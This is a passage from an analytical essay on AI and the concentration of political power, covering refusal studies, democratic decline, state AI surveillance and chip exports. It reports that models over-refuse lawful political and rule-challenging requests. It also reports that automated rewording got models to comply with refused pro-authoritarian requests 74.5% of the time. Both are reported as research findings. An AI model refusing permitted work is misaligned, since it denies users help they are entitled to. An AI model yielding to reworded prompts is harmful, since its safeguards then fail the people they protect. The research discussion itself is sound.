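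Refusal can also help the powerful. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place. Chinese-developed models refused 86 per cent of requests set in China and 24 per cent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. They refused especially often when asked to help people organise, even in support of the government. American models also refused more requests set in China (23 per cent) than in the foreign democracy (none). Models that refuse such requests would make it harder for people to organise the sort of peaceful movement that persuaded Serbia's police not to shoot.

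The refusals were also fragile. In a separate test with requests that would help an authoritarian government, Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword the requests that the Chinese-developed models had refused in English. The models then complied in 74.5 per cent of cases.

Models seem to respect rules even when the rules don't deserve it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help users get round rules that were deeply unjust or absurd, had justified exceptions, or came from an illegitimate authority. Models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined to help.

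This exposes a gap in the proposal that AI should refuse *unlawful* seizures of power. Such refusal protects people while the law is still against the would-be ruler, but once he has won, he writes the law. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which stripped German Jews of citizenship, were valid German law. Refusal on legal grounds therefore helps mostly in the left-hand column of the two-by-two table, where the danger lies according to the strategic account, and much less in the right-hand column, where it lies according to the fanaticism account.

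AI systems could instead refuse lawful orders that were clearly evil, as we would want a soldier to do. But then someone has to decide what counts as evil. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who objects that the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude may let it decide "who to grant power to". Hall recounts that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out uses such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in early 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, similarly accused the company itself of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

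Milošević's officers each had to decide whether to shoot, and nobody could change all their minds at once. Thousands of copies of one AI model share the same training, so if one would refuse an order, the rest probably would too. But whoever controls the training can remove that refusal from every copy, so a ruler with his own developers or a stolen model does not have to persuade anyone.

### The wish to punish forever

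If no restraint remained, the outcome would depend on V. Althaus and colleagues tried to measure an extreme version of V. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether, if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They also asked whether respondents would create a system "that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and whether the world should have such a system.

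A response counted as concerning only if the respondent agreed with a statement (5 or more on a seven-point scale), chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
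| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

These numbers are alarming, but they are weak evidence about what anyone would do, because the question is abstract and agreeing has no consequences. Althaus and colleagues warn that the samples do not represent the six countries, that translation may have changed the meaning, and that many people gave inconsistent answers. If the 1,084 people were evenly divided, each country had about 180, and a result of 12 per cent would be about 22 people, with a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points. Someone who habitually agrees and picks the most extreme option would also pass all three tests, though the screening may have removed many such people.

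The pattern across countries does not clearly support the concern about religion. China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, is in the higher group, and mainly Muslim Pakistan is in the lower one. Althaus and colleagues worry most about religious fanatics who might use AI to build the hell their scriptures describe, although they know of no serious theologian who has advocated this.

Rulers also differ from typical survey respondents. Agreement with creating hell was correlated with measures of sadism (0.25) and fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), so fanatical rulers may be more likely than most people to hold this wish, though correlations of that size leave most of the variation unexplained. But a single ruler with this wish might be enough to carry it out. If only a tenth of the people who gave the concerning answer meant it, that would still be at least one respondent in a hundred.

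Past rulers' treatment of captured enemies gives some further evidence. Althaus and colleagues point out that torture in the Gulag and in Khmer Rouge prisons often seemed to go beyond what interrogation or deterrence required, which suggests that some rulers or guards wanted the suffering itself. But the Khmer Rouge killed nearly everyone they held at Tuol Sleng, their main interrogation centre, usually within months. Stalin's police sent most of those they arrested into exile or to camps, usually for fixed terms, and generally shot those condemned to death soon after sentencing. Neither regime seems to have aimed to make its enemies suffer for as long as possible, although neither could have kept a prisoner in pain for centuries.

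## Whether democratic control of AI would be a safeguard

If AI could free a ruler from depending on other people, an obvious precaution is to keep the most advanced systems away from rulers likely to abuse them. Althaus and colleagues want liberal democracies to control the technology instead. This would protect people only if the leading democracies stay democratic and don't supply AI to partners who will use it against civilians. Their institutions would also have to catch a government that uses AI in secret or beyond its legal powers.

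If these three conditions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only 51 per cent. But they probably aren't independent. A president who had weakened Congress would find it easier both to misuse AI in secret and to sell it to an abusive ally, so the conditions are likely to hold or fail together.

### Whether the leading democracies will stay democratic

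Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the precaution depends mainly on the United States. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, uses the judgements of thousands of experts to rate each country from 0 to 1 on its elections and on the limits on its government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about its level in 1965, and no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy. The rating for Congress's power to constrain the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year.

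| Country | Part in AI | V-Dem score, 2025 | Rank out of 179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral's models | 0.80 | 9 |
| Netherlands | ASML's chip-making machines | 0.77 | 18 |
| South Korea | Memory chips | 0.74 | 22 |
| Canada | Cohere's models | 0.74 | 23 |
| Japan | Chip-making materials and equipment | 0.73 | 24 |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced chips | 0.70 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's headquarters | 0.69 | 30 |
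| Israel | Chip design and military AI | 0.59 | 48 |
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia | 0.57 | 51 |
| United Arab Emirates | Large data centres | – | Lowest fifth |
| China | DeepSeek and Huawei | – | Lowest tenth |

The democracy with the most advanced AI has the lowest score of the democracies in the table. Its exact rank means little, since about twenty countries, from Vanuatu at 42nd to São Tomé and Príncipe at 61st, score within one standard deviation of it. But its score fell by 0.18 in 2025 alone, more than three times the standard deviation.

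Pew Research Center (2026) found that three ratings all show American democracy weakening over the past decade, but by different amounts. V-Dem's score for the country fell by 24 per cent in 2025, while Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lowered its score by only 3 points, from 84 to 81 out of 100, and still rates the country "Free". However, no other country that Freedom House rates Free fell further. The Century Foundation's *United States Democracy Meter* (2026) gave the country 57 out of 100 overall and cut its rating for the executive branch from 9 to 3 out of 10.

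Political scientists are split too. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) surveyed 568 of them in July 2026. About 55 per cent thought the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, while 41 per cent thought the elections were unfair and the checks weak. On average they rated American democracy 60 out of 100, up from a low of 53 in April 2025. They had recently given Britain 83 and Canada 88.

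*Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, from the conservative opinion site Liberty Nation, argues that such ratings reflect the raters' politics. The objection has some merit, because Bright Line Watch adjusts some of its experts' forecasts for a record of excessive pessimism. But when it put the same question to the public, 32 per cent of Republicans also chose unfair elections and weak checks, the same share as among Democrats. Republicans and Democrats may have had different reasons, since only a quarter of Republicans thought elections were free of widespread fraud.

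The dispute is partly about what democracy requires. The president's supporters argue that his control over federal agencies makes officials answer to someone the voters chose. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court removed legal protections for the heads of independent agencies, and at least three-quarters of the experts consider the ruling a threat to democracy.

V-Dem re-scores elections only in the years when they take place, so its 2025 figure still reflects the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. In the November 2026 midterms, the Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped seven Senate seats (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). This is good evidence that American voters can still take power away from a governing party, but it doesn't show that the new Congress will restrain the president, or what his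 successor will do. The experts expected a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins in 2028 and 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump does, though their own politics may have widened the gap.

### Whether institutions would catch hidden uses of AI

Courts and legislatures can check only what they know about. American courts kept most of their strength in 2025, when V-Dem's score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, and the Supreme Court later ruled against the president's tariffs. But the tariffs were public, and people can't sue over an AI system they don't know exists. Finding such systems is mainly the job of congressional investigators and internal watchdogs. Nord and colleagues' rating of how readily Congress investigates the executive fell from 3.7 out of 4 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and the president fired the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies.

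In *From Democracies to Autocracies* (June 2026), Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared how democracies and autocracies use AI in practice. They chose six systems with good public documentation, each from a different country. Using audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and news investigations, they traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea through procurement, testing and launch to oversight and its current state. They looked for features that helped a government to coerce people, escape accountability, control information, punish opponents in advance or exclude minorities, and for safeguards that existed only on paper.

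| System | Where | What it does | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates in over 6,000 cities | Police log vague reasons for searches, and informal sharing helps federal agencies get round state laws |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects for 13 police forces | Officers have wide discretion and no specific law limits them |
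| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flags possible welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Gaza (Israeli army) | Marks suspected militants | Analysts reportedly skipped the required checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines biometric, medical and location data on Uyghurs | Officials detain people on arbitrary grounds |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro payments by face | By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 people over protests |

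Sania and colleagues found that these features "do not map neatly to regime type", although they had expected large differences between regimes. Both democracies and autocracies merged large databases, exempted the police from rules, and relied on users to follow safeguards that nobody enforced.

The finding is a good reason not to assume that an AI system is safe because an elected government runs it, but it doesn't show that democracies use AI as harmfully as autocracies do. Sania and colleagues set aside the systems' scale and impact, so a wrongly flagged welfare claim and mass detention in Xinjiang can both count as excluding a minority. They also left the study of features that restrain abuse to later research, and those features are what would make democratic control a safeguard.

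The results hint at a difference between the democratic and autocratic systems. Amsterdam's is the only system that officials are confirmed to have scrapped. They did so after a series of bias audits, and the city used its published test results to justify the decision. Outside evaluators also tested the British vans. However, four democratic systems and two autocratic ones are too few to generalise from.

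The American case is probably the most worrying for anyone relying on democratic checks. Neighbourhood associations and businesses own the data from Flock's local cameras, and no single body is responsible for its use. A federal agency can therefore get access to a large surveillance network without asking Congress to approve or fund one.

### Who supplies authoritarian states

Democracies could keep their own governments in check and still sell AI to dictators. In 2025 and 2026, American and Chinese suppliers both did business with authoritarian states, though on very different terms.

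| Supplier | Buyer | Technology | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | G42 (UAE) and Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, approved in November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements |
| United States | Companies in China | Nvidia's older H200 chips, case by case from January 2026 | No military use, independent testing, a cap on volume and a 25 per cent cut for the US government |
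| Geedge Networks (China) | Pakistan, Burma, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan | Systems to monitor and censor the internet | None |

The Gulf sales are part of a much larger plan. In May 2025 the United States scrapped a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries, and agreed with the UAE on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. American officials have worried mainly that the chips or their output might reach China. The published conditions don't cover how the buyers' governments treat people at home, or the UAE's alleged arming of the RSF in Sudan, which it denies.

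A leak of more than 100,000 Geedge documents made the company's sales public in September 2025. That month Amnesty International traced Pakistan's surveillance systems to suppliers in several countries. Geedge had provided the core of Pakistan's internet filter, with components from an American and a French company. German technology for intercepting phone calls had come through a firm in the UAE. V-Dem classifies Pakistan as an autocracy.

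The European Union has tried to regulate such sales since 2021. If the authorities warn an exporter that a buyer may use a surveillance tool for internal repression, the exporter needs a licence even if the tool is not on the EU's control list. This rule depends on governments knowing what the buyer intends, and components sold through a middleman are hard to trace.

### How far the Cold War comparison holds

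These deals resemble Cold War sponsorship in that a democracy strengthens an authoritarian partner because it fears a rival power will otherwise do so, and gives less weight to how the partner treats its people. Buying from both sides also has a Cold War precedent, since Indonesia's army had Soviet weapons and American help in 1965.

Suharto needed Western credit, which gave his foreign supporters leverage over him. The Gulf states, by contrast, pay for their chips and invest heavily in American companies, so the United States would lose more by threatening them.

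On the other hand, a supplier can withdraw some AI services after selling them, which it cannot do with rifles. Under a preliminary agreement that Reuters described in May 2025, American companies would run about four-fifths of the advanced chips going to the UAE. They could cut off an abusive customer, as Microsoft did with the Israeli intelligence unit. They would have less control over chips the buyer owned, and a determined government could seize any data centre on its territory.

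The Gulf monarchies buying AI also differ from the governments that killed the most people with American support, which were mostly fighting rebels or eliminating political rivals. The monarchies face no comparable threat at home, so on the strategic account AI is unlikely to cause a massacre there soon. But it might help them stay in power indefinitely or support killing in other countries. Rulers who received Cold War military aid still needed soldiers who would obey them, and later AI systems might remove that need.

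### How fast democracies correct themselves

The record on Indonesia is discouraging for those who argue that democracy can recognise and repair its mistakes. The American government opened many of its embassy files only in 2017, about 52 years after the killings and nine years after Suharto's death. The files helped historians but came too late to save anyone. Newspapers had reported the massacres at the time, so the delay mainly concealed the American role.

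Elections can work much faster when voters know about a problem and care about it. Polish democracy declined from 2015 until voters removed the government in 2023, and Brazilians voted out Jair Bolsonaro in 2022 after a similar decline. Nord and colleagues count five countries, including these two, that reversed the decline before democracy broke down. But they count 44 countries where democracy is declining, and Poland had not regained its 2015 level of democracy by 2025.

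Democracies take longer to correct secret programmes. The US National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the details in 2013, after three presidential elections had passed, and Congress ended the programme in 2015. A more automated agency might employ fewer people who could leak such details.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to think that even elections could be too slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI might soon produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions work no faster than they do now. At that pace, the two years between congressional elections would bring roughly as much technological change as 20 years do now, and the 14 years it took to end the phone-records programme would bring 140 years' worth. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who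 thought the American government would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

Correction also has to come before a government has entrenched itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes "a stable unremovable totalitarian regime" among the disasters humanity could not learn from, because it would get no second chance. If a government could entrench itself with AI in three or four years, an election might come in time, but an investigation that took ten years would not.

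AI could also speed up correction. Investigators could use it to search government records, but only if they had access to the records and to good enough AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI advisers to improve decisions considerably. Checks made before a system is used, such as approval by a court or legislature, depend much less on speed.

### The case for relying on democracies anyway

Democratic control of AI could be unreliable and still be better than the alternatives. Full democracies have rarely begun mass killings at home. That record is less reassuring for a country whose legislature has stopped checking its executive, because Hazlett found a much higher risk in mixed regimes than in full democracies.

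Public accountability matters even when it is weak. Around 7 million Americans protested against the president on a single day in October 2025, and a year later voters took Congress away from his party. The Chinese and Saudi governments don't allow their opponents to do either. Critics could also study the American and British policing systems without going into exile.

The alternatives to democratic control also have serious problems. China, the democracies' strongest rival in AI, is in the lowest tenth of V-Dem's democracy ranking. A private company answers to its owners and has no duty to the public. In an international body that gave every country one vote, autocracies would have a majority, since V-Dem counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Relying on AI systems alone to refuse bad orders is not yet safe, because users can easily get around refusals by rewording their requests.

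This is a good case for preferring democracies to autocracies, but a much weaker one for letting a single democracy, or a single president, control the most powerful AI systems alone.

### What each side would do

People who mainly fear fanatical regimes and people who mainly fear unchecked power favour some of the same policies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, for example, recommends both strengthening democracies and preventing AI-enabled coups. The two groups disagree about how much to help democracies get ahead in AI.

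| Policy | Main argument for it | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | They deny dangerous regimes computing power | The government waives them for favoured buyers, or China supplies good enough substitutes |
| A large lead for democracies | No fanatical state could dominate the world | The leading democracy becomes authoritarian or misuses its lead |
| Limits on any single holder of power | They protect people even from a government that used to be democratic | Nobody can enforce them, or a rival without such limits gets ahead |
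| Conditions on partners | They reduce a democracy's part in abuses abroad | The executive ignores them, or the partner finds another supplier |

A large lead is the riskiest of these policies if American democracy keeps weakening, because whoever controlled the government would inherit it. Export controls carry a milder version of this risk, because keeping chips from China leaves more of the world's computing power in the United States. The H200 decision also shows that a president can relax the controls when he wants the revenue or thinks the sales will serve American interests.

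MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a compromise: spread data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies, and keep the best AI available to many parties within and between countries. The supply chain is already partly spread out in this way. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all make things that American AI companies need, and all score well above the United States on V-Dem's index. They could in principle withhold supplies from an American government that had seized unlawful powers, but Taiwan, Japan and South Korea might not dare, because they depend on American military protection.

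Wider access also makes AI models harder to protect from theft, because each additional site that stores a model is another target. Developers can reduce this problem by letting many people use a model while only a few organisations hold the files needed to run it. But those organisations could then cut everyone else off, so legislatures would need to limit when they may do so.

Placing conditions on partners is the most direct response to the history of sponsorship. The Leahy laws restrict military aid, but they don't cover chips that a Gulf company buys with its own money. A stronger rule could require American companies to operate the chips, keep records of large-scale use, and suspend service if a court or independent inspector found that the customer was using it for mass repression. The inspector would need protection from dismissal by the president, which would be hard to arrange within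 the executive branch after *Trump v. Slaughter*.
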